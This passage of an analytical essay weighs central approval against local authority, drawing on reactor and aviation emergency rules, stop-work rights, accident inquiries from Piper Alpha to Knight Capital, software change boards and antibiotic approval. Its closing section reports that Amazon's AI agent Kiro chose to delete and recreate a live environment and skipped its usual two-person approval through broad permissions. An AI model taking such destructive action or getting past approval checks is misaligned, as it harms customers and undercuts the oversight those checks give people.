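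An internal review group had wanted the most senior available people from both the company and the regulator to agree to any departure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided not to require its own staff's agreement because there would be no time to get it in the emergencies the rule was meant for. Requiring it would also tend to move responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator, whose staff at the plant might not be qualified to judge the action. Anyone who proposes sending urgent decisions to a distant approver has to answer the same objections.

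The regulator instead planned to check afterwards. The company would phone in advance if it had time, and otherwise as soon as possible. Under the proposal, the regulator might sometimes disagree with what the operators had done, but would penalise only actions that were unreasonable in the circumstances. Aghion and Tirole's model includes a similar arrangement.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft clarification, explains that a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If more senior company staff are available, the decision passes up to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor a licensed operator's agreement. The decision therefore moves towards seniority, rather than towards expertise as high-reliability research recommends. When the rule was first proposed,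 one commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained in the reasons behind the specifications. A senior manager without a licence may not know those reasons either.

The same regulation contains a second exception that works from the top down. In a national security emergency, a plant may depart from its licence to meet objectives that the national command authority has set and passed on through the regulator. The two exceptions differ because operators in the control room can see that the core is in danger, but can't tell what the country's security requires.

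Pilots have a broader power. Section 91.3 of the US aviation rules, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, gives that pilot final authority over how to operate the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations to the extent the emergency requires, but must send a written report afterwards if the regulator asks for one. A pilot who departs from an air traffic control clearance must tell the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

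In both cases, the regulator has approved acting in a type of situation in advance and left a qualified person on the spot to recognise it. The invented firm could similarly let any team cut off a server that is leaking customer data and report it to the duty engineer afterwards.

### Starting and stopping

Factories and oil platforms give the power to stop work to far more people. Toyota lets assembly workers stop the production line when they find a problem. US law requires something similar on offshore oil and gas facilities. The training company OSHAcademy summarises the rule as giving everyone the authority to stop work if danger is imminent. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), anyone who receives a stop order must obey it immediately. Work can resume only when the one person who holds "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides that the danger is over or never existed.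 Someone must then record that decision in writing.

There seems to be a pattern in which organisations centralise the power to start something dangerous and distribute the power to stop it:

| | Who may start or resume | Who may stop or refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Carrier landing** | Central control on the ship | Even the most junior sailor on deck |
| **Offshore work after a stop order** | The person with ultimate work authority | Everyone on the facility |
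| **Nuclear launch** | The president | Anyone in the chain of command who receives an illegal order |

The break-even calculation helps explain why, because a mistaken stop often causes only a short delay. If each mistaken stop loses only 5% of a sound change's value, the break-even ratio falls from 6.2 to about 0.3 for a first check, and from 29 to about 1.5 for a second. At those ratios, it makes sense to let several people stop the same action.

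Even rare mistaken stops can add up when many people have the power to stop an operation. If 20 people watch an operation and each independently stops 1% of sound actions by mistake, about 18% of sound actions will be interrupted at least once. On a carrier, this is tolerable if the aircraft has enough fuel for another approach. If the aircraft is almost out of fuel, stopping the landing may be more dangerous than letting it continue.

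Letting people on the spot stop work but requiring approval for unusual actions works when the system is safe while everyone waits. A reactor in an accident or an aircraft in trouble may have no safe way to pause, and stopping something can make the situation worse. At Three Mile Island, operators followed their training and cut back the emergency water that kept the core cool, which worsened the accident. The emergency rules for reactors and aircraft therefore let a senior operator or the pilot in command, but not everyone present, start unusual actions as well as stop normal ones.

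Some stops are also hard to reverse. Halting one of the invented firm's agents before it deletes a folder does little harm, but halting one halfway through moving a database could leave the records split between the old system and the new one. Any engineer should be able to block the move before it starts, but after that, it may be safest to let it finish.

US rules for new nuclear reactors let automated systems make some safety decisions but keep humans in charge of unusual exceptions. *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a licensing framework published in March 2026, covers load following, in which a plant changes its output to match demand for electricity. It allows this only if a licensed operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse a demand that threatens safe operation. A departure from the licence in an emergency still needs approval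 from a qualified person.

A right to stop also does little good if people are afraid to use it. On the US submarine Greeneville, a sonar operator and a technician failed to question their captain's actions although their job descriptions required it, according to APSF (2003), a foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia. To do so, they would have had to challenge the most powerful person aboard. The carriers' practice of not punishing mistaken stops may therefore matter as much as the formal authority to stop.

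### What a good safety record can hide

In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan published a study comparing accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system with the predictions of both theories. *Accidents, Normal* reports that he found high-reliability theory inadequate. The organisations often failed to learn from accidents, or drew lessons that made things worse, because they were protecting their own interests. Safety also lost out to production pressure and a "macho" culture. The entry is sympathetic to Perrow's side, but the findings are a serious problem for a theory that depends on training, shared goals and learning from mistakes.

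The nuclear arsenal also shows why a clean record can mislead. Feaver told the Senate that the United States has never had a truly catastrophic nuclear accident, but that it is now publicly known to have had "far too many close calls". Before those close calls became public, anyone judging the system by its visible disasters would have considered it highly reliable.

Carrier records have a similar gap. Before each landing, crews set four engines that control the cables which catch the aircraft. By April 1987 the Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. But the Navy did not treat wrong settings as reportable if they were corrected in time, and nobody kept a record of them. We would need to know how many there were to judge how well distributed checking worked. If there were thousands, the crew's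 vigilance prevented many accidents, but if there were hardly any, the landings may have been safe mainly because the teams rarely made mistakes.

Even a long run without an incident leaves the true incident rate uncertain. Rochlin and colleagues report that nobody on the Carl Vinson could recall a reportable incident with the cables in its first 70,000 landings. If the true rate were one incident per 23,000 landings, a ship would still have about a one in 20 chance of completing that many landings without one. This calculation assumes that the crew remembered every reportable incident.

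The original carrier research also had no comparison group. The researchers chose organisations that seemed to succeed and looked for what they had in common. If organisations with poor records also let junior staff halt work, the practice can't explain the difference. Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged that their comparisons with other organisations were far from complete. They predicted that the Soviet navy, which was more rigid and gave its sailors less training on the job, would probably lose lives while learning to operate large carriers. But the Soviet navy had no experience with such ships, so an accident would not have shown that rigid authority was the cause.

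The choice of what to study limits the findings further. *Organizing for Reliability* later noted that the original researchers had studied units that did not necessarily represent the larger organisations around them. A carrier also has to navigate, handle weapons and feed its crew, and success on the flight deck is weak evidence of who should decide in those areas. Dulac and colleagues also object to how high reliability was defined. One of the Berkeley researchers had proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not. Almost any organisation can give a large number, since something could go wrong every second. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and they point out that carrier landings have a relatively high rate.

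Studying only failures has the opposite problem. *Accidents, Normal* observes that investigators blame an accident on the conditions they find at the plant, but that nobody investigates the plants that had the same conditions and no accident.

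## What did accident inquiries find about who held the decision?

Official inquiries can often establish who could have prevented or limited a disaster, what that person knew and how long they had to act. In three well-known accidents, people waited for permission from someone far away or received orders that conflicted with better local information. A fourth, at the trading firm Knight Capital, seems to show a need for more oversight, because nobody checked one technician's work.

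### Piper Alpha: waiting for orders from shore

On 6 July 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Piper shared an oil export line with two neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. Occidental operated Piper and Claymore, and Texaco operated Tartan.

The accident began when an approval system failed. Piper used permits to work, which are forms that supervisors sign before maintenance starts and again before equipment returns to service. When one pump stopped that evening, the crew decided to restart a second one that was awaiting maintenance. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, reports that a production supervisor signed off the second pump's permit and that a maintenance supervisor then signed it too. But the day shift had also removed that pump's safety valve, under a separate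 permit. The safety office filed suspended permits by trade rather than location, according to Macleod and Richardson in *Piper Alpha*, and the valve was one floor above the pump. The two signatures gave little protection because neither supervisor seems to have known about the other permit.

After the explosion at about 10 p.m., Piper's control-room operator pressed the emergency stop without asking anyone. This shut Piper's wells but not those of the neighbouring platforms, Claymore and Tartan. An emergency valve on the export line apparently failed to close tightly, so oil from those platforms could flow backwards onto the burning Piper platform.

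Each platform had a manager who was legally in charge of it. The managers of Claymore and Tartan learned of the fire shortly before 10:20 p.m. but kept producing while they waited for orders from Aberdeen. Tartan began to shut down its oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Macleod and Richardson blame the delay on the loss of communications with Piper, so the managers also lacked information and could not easily tell that their own oil might be feeding the fire.

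Macleod and Richardson think an earlier shutdown would probably have helped, because the returning oil fed a fire that heated the gas pipelines until they burst. But they consider the platform doomed from 10:20, when the first gas pipeline burst. If the managers heard about the fire only minutes before that, even an immediate shutdown would have come too late to prevent the first rupture. Waiting for permission explains the next 20 to 40 minutes of delay. Shutting down sooner in that period might have slowed the fire before two more gas lines burst, at 10:50 and 11:20, while many of the crew were still aboard.

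On Piper itself, the crew needed an order to escape, but nobody gave one. Many men gathered in the accommodation block to wait for helicopters, which could not land because of the smoke. At least 81 of them were still inside when the block slid into the sea. Everyone who survived had found their own way to the water. The energy secretary told Parliament that Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had concluded that fewer might have died if someone had told the men to escape by any means they could (Hansard, 1990).

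Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that every operator should prepare a safety case, a formal assessment of its platform's major hazards and how it controls them, and that a single regulator should review it. This recommendation was not about who may stop production. The government had separately introduced rules on emergency shutdown valves. With a reliable valve at the receiving end of a pipeline, a burning platform depends less on a manager many miles away.

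### Überlingen: a controller and a machine disagree

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people aboard died. The aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths, under the control of one air traffic controller in Zurich.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), describes a controller who was covering two workstations while his colleague rested. He was also guiding a delayed aircraft towards a nearby airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual collision warning. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their screens but could not reach him by phone. *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a Code7700 case study for pilots, says the controller did not know that his warning system was off.

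Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is close. The controller noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. One of the Tupolev pilots said that the system "says climb", and another replied that the controller was "guiding us down", according to the transcript in the BFU appendices. The Tupolev crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. Eight seconds before the impact, TCAS told the Tupolev crew to climb faster.

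Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source. The aircraft met at 34,890 feet, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. The controller's instruction became fatal because he could not see the TCAS instruction to the Boeing's crew, who did not report their descent until the last seconds.

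According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators found the international regulations ambiguous about whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. National regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the regulations differently. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, later made clear that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. The investigators also blamed Skyguide, the controller's employer, which for years had tolerated having only one person on duty at night.

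There are good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller in this situation. TCAS measures the other aircraft's distance and height about once a second, while a controller's radar picture updates more slowly. The two TCAS units coordinate so that they give opposite advice. They also alert the pilots directly, whereas a controller has to notice the conflict, choose an instruction and transmit it on a shared radio channel.

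The rule also has to be the same for everybody. Suppose, with invented figures, that each crew independently follows TCAS 90% of the time and the controller otherwise. The two crews would then follow different sources in 18% of conflicts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), which is when they are most likely to make matters worse. The investigators could also have ended the confusion by recommending that crews put the controller first, but TCAS would then have lost its purpose as a last resort. In a passage that FlightGlobal quotes, they described TCAS as a "last line of defence" and said that following its advice was the only response it allowed.

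This rule requires pilots to do what would normally count as automation bias, which makes sense here because checking the advice would use up the time in which it is useful. The rule is much weaker support for letting AI agents overrule people in general, because TCAS deals only with a narrow problem over the next few seconds and controllers still plan the traffic the rest of the time.

### Fukushima: the order to stop the seawater

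The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost almost all its power after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, and its operators struggled to cool the reactors. The next day, fresh water for Unit 1 was running out. At about noon the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered his staff to prepare to pump in seawater, and the president of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) approved, according to TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance*.

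Critics later accused TEPCO of hesitating because salt water would ruin an expensive reactor. The company's *The Decision to Inject Seawater* rejects this and argues that, without fresh water, there was no other choice. TEPCO has an obvious interest in that account, but a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 that afternoon also caused delay by damaging the hoses and forcing workers to start again. Seawater began to flow at 7:04 p.m.

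About 20 minutes later, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office phoned Yoshida and told him to stop. Officials there were still discussing whether seawater might restart a nuclear chain reaction, and the executive thought the company needed the prime minister's agreement first. Headquarters backed the executive. Yet before the pumping began, the industry minister had told TEPCO to use seawater. The order to stop was therefore based on TEPCO's guess about what the prime minister wanted, not on a decision he had made.

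Yoshida quietly told the worker in charge of the pumps to ignore what he was about to say. He then announced over the video link to headquarters that the injection would stop, but the pumps kept running. In May, TEPCO said publicly that it had interrupted the injection for 55 minutes, and it corrected this several days later. Feaver had warned the Senate about this kind of hidden workaround, although here the subordinate's judgement was better than the order. The workaround left headquarters with a false picture of the reactor for more than two months.

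Yoshida's disobedience probably made little difference to Unit 1, because most of its fuel had already melted by then. But he could not confirm that, and keeping water flowing was sensible given what he knew.

The delay in venting Unit 1 is weaker evidence against central control than many accounts suggest, because the staff lacked the means to vent for far longer than they lacked permission. Venting releases steam and gas to relieve the pressure around a reactor, but also releases radioactive material. Yoshida ordered his staff to prepare for it just after midnight on 12 March, and the government had agreed by about 1:30 a.m. The pressure did not fall until about 2:30 that afternoon. The staff spent most of those 13 hours reading drawings in the dark, waiting for residents to leave and trying to open valves without power in areas with dangerous radiation.

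The prime minister suspected that TEPCO was stalling and flew to the plant that morning to demand progress. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* found that this intervention took up the plant staff's time and confused the chain of command. The commission, which Japan's parliament, the National Diet, had set up, wanted clear boundaries between the government's responsibilities and the company's.

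People close to the equipment also made serious mistakes. Early on 13 March, operators at Unit 3 shut down its emergency cooling pump because they feared it would break. They expected to switch to another source of water, but could not open the valves that would have lowered the reactor's pressure enough for the weaker pumps to work. Yoshida did not learn of the shutdown for about an hour, and the reactor went more than six hours without water. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the government's inquiry, criticises the plant for not having an alternative ready. Someone with a wider view might have asked what would happen if the valves didn't open.

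### Knight Capital: nobody checked the eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault to an incomplete installation. From 27 July, Knight installed new code on the eight servers that ran its order router, the program that sends orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one. Nobody else reviewed the work, and no written procedure required a review.

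The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an older function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. That function split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop when it had filled the original. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that kept count, without testing whether the old function still worked. So when customers' orders reached the eighth server, it turned on the old function and kept buying and selling after the orders had been filled. It made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders.

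The SEC believes that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. Suppose a second technician's check costs $200 and has an 80% chance of finding a missed server (both figures are invented). If a missed server always led to a $460 million loss, the check would be worthwhile even if technicians missed a server in only one of about 1.8 million installations. Most missed servers would do far less damage, but the check would still be easy to justify, and Knight had several days to do it.

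Any competent colleague could have acted as the second technician by logging in and looking at the eight servers, so the check did not need a central approver. Knight already had approval from its chief executive, because the regulator's rule requires a firm's chief executive to certify its risk controls every year. The chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, after eight senior employees had signed statements of their own. In it, the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and didn't notice that this fell short of what the rule required. The firm's reviews before the accident had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned, so all nine people signed without knowing about this weakness.

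An approval gate would have been a poor remedy once the market opened, because the firm needed to stop trading immediately. Knight gave its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They tried to fix the problem while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. That turned on the old function on those servers too, which made the problem worse. An approver who shared their mistaken diagnosis would probably have agreed to the change.

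Software could have stopped the trades much sooner. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to anything that could block orders. The screen staff used to monitor the account did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At a steady rate, these would have passed $2 million in less than a second. The account also held positions from other sources, so Knight might have needed a higher limit to avoid stopping legitimate trades, but the unwanted positions would have passed even $100 million in about 40 seconds.

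Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under this rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, responded to incidents and linked its financial limits to automatic controls on orders.

### Authority, information and time

People can fail to act because they aren't allowed to, because they don't know enough or because they have too little time. The four accidents involve several decisions, which failed for different reasons:

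| Decision | Who could make it | Main thing missing | Time available | Would a central approver have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restarting Piper's pump | Supervisors on the platform | Information about the valve | Minutes | Only if the approver had seen both permits |
| Stopping oil from Claymore and Tartan | Each platform's manager | Information, and readiness to act without orders | Minutes | No, waiting for one prolonged the flow |
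| Avoiding the collision at Überlingen | The pilots | A clear rule about whom to obey | 43 seconds | No |
| Continuing the seawater at Fukushima | The superintendent, until headquarters overruled him | Undisputed authority | None to spare | No |
| Shutting down Unit 3's cooling pump | The operators | A tested alternative | Probably enough to consult | Possibly |
| Installing Knight's new code | One technician | A second look at the servers | Days | Yes, but a colleague would have been enough |
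| Disconnecting Knight's router | Technology staff | Clear guidance and an automatic limit | Seconds to minutes | No |

Fukushima was the only case in which a lack of authority was the main obstacle, and Yoshida got round it by deceiving his superiors. The managers of Claymore and Tartan already had formal authority but acted as if they did not, so granting it to them would have changed little. They needed to know in advance that a fire on Piper was a reason to shut down, and that nobody would blame them for the lost production if the fire turned out to be minor. The carriers' habit of congratulating sailors who stop flight operations serves the same purpose.

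More information would have helped the supervisors who restarted the pump on Piper Alpha, whether they were on the platform or in Aberdeen. A more senior person would not have learned that a valve was missing just by being given the decision.

When time is short, better information may arrive too late to use. Pilots with half a minute to act cannot weigh TCAS's advice against a controller's, so regulators decided in advance which to follow. Automatic trading limits are also set in advance. Like the emergency rules for reactors, these are still forms of central control, but they do not make anyone wait for a decision.

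An approver would have helped at Knight. They would have had days to look, could have seen the servers directly and could have delayed the installation with almost no harm. The same conditions hold for much of the software organisations install, but they did not hold in the emergencies at Piper, Überlingen and Fukushima, where waiting was dangerous.

### What inquiries into failures cannot show

These inquiries studied only failures, so they can't show how often each arrangement works. The Knight inquiry, for example, could not count the unreviewed installations that went well. The SEC mentions that other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing software. Comparing how often those groups made mistakes would have been better evidence for a second review than one disaster, but those figures are not in the SEC's order.

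Investigators also know which warnings turned out to matter. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the faulty function. Knight had not designed messages of this type as alerts, and staff didn't usually read them. We can't tell how easy these would have been to notice without knowing how many harmless ones arrived on other mornings.

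In a speech 30 years after Piper Alpha, Cullen said that signs of danger very often come before major accidents. He described a 1986 consultants' report warning Occidental that a prolonged high-pressure gas fire would be almost impossible to fight. Ignoring such a specific warning was a serious failure, whatever happened later. But looking back from an accident will always turn up warnings, and it misses similar warnings that weren't followed by one.

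Hindsight affects views of disobedience too. Yoshida is remembered as right because the reactor needed water. The Tupolev's pilots also received conflicting instructions, and they obeyed the human controller rather than TCAS, as their airline's manual encouraged them to. If TCAS had been faulty that night, people might have praised them for the same choice. The case for following TCAS rests mainly on how the system works, and would be almost as strong if the two aircraft had narrowly missed each other.

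Some of the evidence also comes from parties with a stake in the findings. Knight settled without admitting or denying the regulator's findings. Most of the physical evidence from Piper sank and none of the platform's senior managers survived, so the inquiry had to rely heavily on witnesses and could identify only the most likely cause of the first explosion.

The Fukushima inquiry reduced selection bias by also studying a plant that avoided disaster, Fukushima Daini, which the same tsunami hit a few miles south of Daiichi. The Investigation Committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* describes how Daini's staff lowered the reactors' pressure in stages and brought in another source of water. At Daiichi's Unit 2, staff did not begin to monitor an important pressure and temperature until 4:30 a.m. on 14 March, more than two days into the accident. TEPCO ran both plants from the same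 headquarters with much the same chain of command, so formal authority is unlikely to explain the difference. Preparation may explain part of it, but Daini had also kept one of its outside power lines, so its staff had working instruments and far more time.

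## Did approval rules reduce failures in companies and hospitals?

Unlike accident inquiries, studies of software changes and antibiotic prescriptions can count successes as well as failures. In software, there is little evidence that approval by a distant board prevents failures. In hospitals, advance approval improved doctors' first choice of drug in one trial, but reviewing prescriptions later reduced antibiotic use more than advance approval did in two of three comparisons.

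### Surveys of software teams

Many companies require software teams to get permission before installing a change, often from a change advisory board, a committee of managers and specialists from outside the team. A 2019 report by DORA, a Google research programme on how companies build and release software, found that teams that needed approval from an outside board or senior manager delivered software more slowly. The report found no evidence that these teams had fewer failed changes.

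For its reports, DORA surveys people who work in software about their organisation's practices and performance, then looks for correlations between the two. Surveys cover far more organisations than anyone could visit, but the answers are respondents' own estimates. Someone can probably tell whether 5% or 30% of their team's changes fail, but telling 2% from 4% is much harder. The survey could therefore easily miss the effect of an approval board that halved an already low failure rate.

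The correlation can also mislead because firms with fragile systems have more reason to set up a board. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all firms have stable systems and half have fragile ones, and that every firm makes the same number of changes. A board prevents a third of failures wherever it exists:

| | Share of firms with a board | Changes that fail without a board | Changes that fail with a board |
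| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Stable systems** | One-third | 2% | 1.3% |
| **Fragile systems** | Two-thirds | 8% | 5.3% |
| **All firms** | Half | 4% | 4% |

A survey of these firms would find no link between boards and failures, even though every board prevents some failures. Boards could also look more effective than they are if cautious firms have boards and also test their software more thoroughly.

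DORA suggests that slow outside approval might do harm by leading teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier. It reports that its data supported this. At the invented firm, where one change in 100 is harmful, a batch of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one harmful change, and the engineers then have 50 changes to check. Batching doesn't create more harmful changes, but a firm that counts failed releases would see its failure rate rise from 1% to about 40%.

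DORA recommends keeping approval, but having a colleague review each change while the team is developing it, with automatic tests to catch what the colleague misses. Boards would still coordinate teams and weigh major business risks. DORA also found that teams did better when they clearly understood how to get a change approved, even if the process stayed the same. Part of the problem with approval may therefore be that teams don't know what the approver wants or how long the answer will take.

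### A million changes at financial firms

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, uses records from a sample of financial firms, which made more than a million changes to their live systems in 2019. Overall, 1.6% of the changes caused an incident, but the rate was 3.8% among the nearly 68,000 "major" changes, which usually need a board's approval. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year.

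The FCA said this raised questions about whether boards work as a safeguard. It suggested that many act more like "flight control", making sure changes don't conflict with each other.

Major changes are more dangerous to begin with, so the 3.8% figure doesn't show that boards fail. People from the firms said these changes are complex and hard to split into smaller pieces. To judge the boards, we would need to know how many major changes would have caused incidents without the boards.

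The approval rate isn't enough to calculate the share of harmful changes a board catches. Suppose a board reviews 100 major changes and approves 92, of which 3.8%, or about 3.5, cause incidents. If three of the eight rejected changes would also have caused incidents, the board has caught 3 of 6.5 harmful changes, or 46%. If all eight were sound, it has caught none and has only blocked useful work. The FCA's figures are consistent with both cases.

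A board can prevent failures without rejecting anything if teams that expect hard questions test more carefully or withdraw weak proposals. But this is a generous interpretation of a board that approves everything. The sampled firms averaged more than 2,000 major changes each, and at the average failure rate, about 80 or more of those would have caused incidents. A board that approved all of these changes could have reduced failures only through what teams did before it met.

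The low failure rate of emergency changes is weak evidence that firms could safely skip checks on other changes. Firms rush emergency changes through with fewer checks, and 1.5% of them caused a new incident, slightly less than for changes in general. However, the FCA points out that a firm fixing an existing incident may not record a new one when the fix goes wrong. Emergency fixes may also be smaller than other changes.

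Some evidence also supports formal control. Firms that had kept the same governance arrangements for more than a year had a lower share of changes that caused incidents than firms with newer arrangements. The FCA concludes that robust governance can help reduce incidents. A rule may well work better once staff have learned what it requires.

But "governance arrangements" include much more than boards, and failures could prompt firms to change their arrangements, rather than result from them. Firms told the FCA that they reviewed their arrangements after working out the lessons of past problems. If a firm rewrites its rules after a bad year, the new rules will be associated with a high failure rate even when they are better than the old ones. The FCA's main request for figures went to only 23 firms, too few to separate these explanations.

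In the FCA's records, firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had fewer failures, which supports DORA's position on batches. DORA also favours DevOps, in which the people who write software help run it. Firms that did more of their work this way had a slightly higher failure rate, though the FCA considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

### Antibiotics: approval before or review after

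Hospitals have come closer to a proper experiment because they can change the rule for the same doctors and see how their prescriptions change. The main alternative to approving restricted antibiotics in advance is later review, in which a specialist checks the treatment some time after it starts and advises the doctor. Specialists who approve by phone often get inaccurate information, so they may do better once they can see how the patient is responding.

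Healio (2016) reported on a trial of the two methods by Tamma and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, which ran from September 2013 to June 2014. Two medical teams began with advance approval and two with later review, and they swapped after four months. Infectious-disease experts judged whether each patient's treatment followed the guidelines:

| | Treatment that broke the guidelines on day 1 | Treatment that broke the guidelines on day 3 |
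| --- | --- | --- |
| **Advance approval** | 34% | 41% |
| **Later review** | 57% | 36% |

Requiring approval in advance led to much better first antibiotic prescriptions than reviewing them later. By the third day, prescriptions were slightly better for the patients under later review, who also received fewer days of antibiotics overall. An approver who sees a request only once can't correct a treatment that stops being appropriate a few days later.

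The swap didn't fully separate the effects of the two methods. Antibiotic use fell in the teams that started with later review, then stayed level when those teams switched to advance approval. Either the doctors remembered what the reviewers had taught them, or advance approval kept use from rising again.

Anderson, Watson and colleagues planned a similar comparison at four hospitals in North Carolina (*Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, 2019). The hospitals refused to try strict advance approval. Their leaders believed that doctors did not want restrictions, and were unwilling to require approval unless specialists were always available to give it. Advance approval needs someone on call at all hours, which smaller organisations may not be able to arrange.

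The researchers settled for a weaker rule. The patient could have the first dose straight away, but a pharmacist then had to approve the drug. Each hospital used this rule for six months and review after about three days for another six:

| | Approval after the first dose | Review after about three days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory culture results available | 28% | 53% |
| Pharmacist judged the drug inappropriate | 20% | 41% |
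| Pharmacist recommended a narrower drug or stopping | 13% | 29% |
| Doctor followed all of the advice | 64% | 54% |
| Antibiotic use compared with the year before | No clear change | About 4% lower |

The later reviewers had laboratory results almost twice as often as the earlier ones, which probably explains why they found more to correct. The pharmacists who gave the advice also decided which drugs were inappropriate, and nobody checked their judgements. They reached fewer than a third of the eligible patients. The trial compares an early check with a late one, so it doesn't show how well strict advance approval would have worked.

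Some doctors avoided the pharmacists whether the check came before or after they prescribed. Of the 80 who answered the question, 25 said they had at least once chosen a different antibiotic to avoid dealing with the pharmacist. This was somewhat more common under later review, but with so few doctors the difference could easily be chance.

A third comparison had the opposite result. According to Relias Media, when one academic medical centre replaced advance approval with later review, doctors used more antibiotics overall, including more of those that kill a wide range of bacteria. Anderson and colleagues report that patients also stayed in hospital longer. This was a before-and-after study at a single centre, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the results.

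The studies may disagree partly because moving the check also changed how much power the specialist had. A doctor can't get a restricted drug without approval, but can usually ignore a later reviewer's advice. In the North Carolina hospitals, doctors completely rejected the later reviewers' advice in 31% of cases. A hospital that replaces binding approval with advisory review may do worse even if the later check is better informed. None of the three studies tested later review by specialists who could overrule the doctor.

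Dropping advance approval doesn't always have a large effect. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) studied large hospitals in Alberta, Canada, that stopped requiring advance approval for some antibiotics in May 2022. Use of those drugs rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. When pharmacists later began reviewing prescriptions, they thought 9.8% of patients needed a change to their prescription.

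Later review does not always achieve its aim either. CIDRAP's *Stewardship intervention fails to reduce antibiotic overuse at discharge, trial finds* describes a randomised trial at ten US hospitals in which reviewing the antibiotics that patients took home did not reduce their use. The reviews did make the best treatment more common for simple infections.

Most of these results concern prescribing, which is only an indirect measure of harm because too little of a drug can also harm a patient. In North Carolina, the length of hospital stays hardly changed under either rule.

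Many hospitals combine advance approval with later review. *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs* found that only three of 60 US children's programmes relied mainly on advance approval, while 32 relied mainly on later review and 25 on both. Yet 86% of the programmes that favoured later review still required advance approval for carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics. They limit advance approval to a short list of drugs for which a bad first choice matters most.

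### Amazon's outages

Amazon disputes both that AI caused its outages in 2025 and 2026 and that it introduced a rule requiring senior people to approve AI-assisted work. People often cite the outages as an argument for such rules.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, let an AI agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost a service for 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it called user error, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said the interruption affected only a service for tracking cloud spending in one of its 39 regions.

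These accounts are compatible. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes. This time it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected, so it could act without those approvals. Amazon then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This is a sensible response, since an approval rule does nothing if the software lets an agent bypass it.

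In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, as Roytburg reported in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). According to the Financial Times, an internal document prepared for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since late summer or autumn 2025, but somebody removed the phrase before the meeting.

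The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presented this as fact. Amazon denied this to Fortune, as Rogelberg noted in *‘Proceed with caution’* (2026). In its own statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki.

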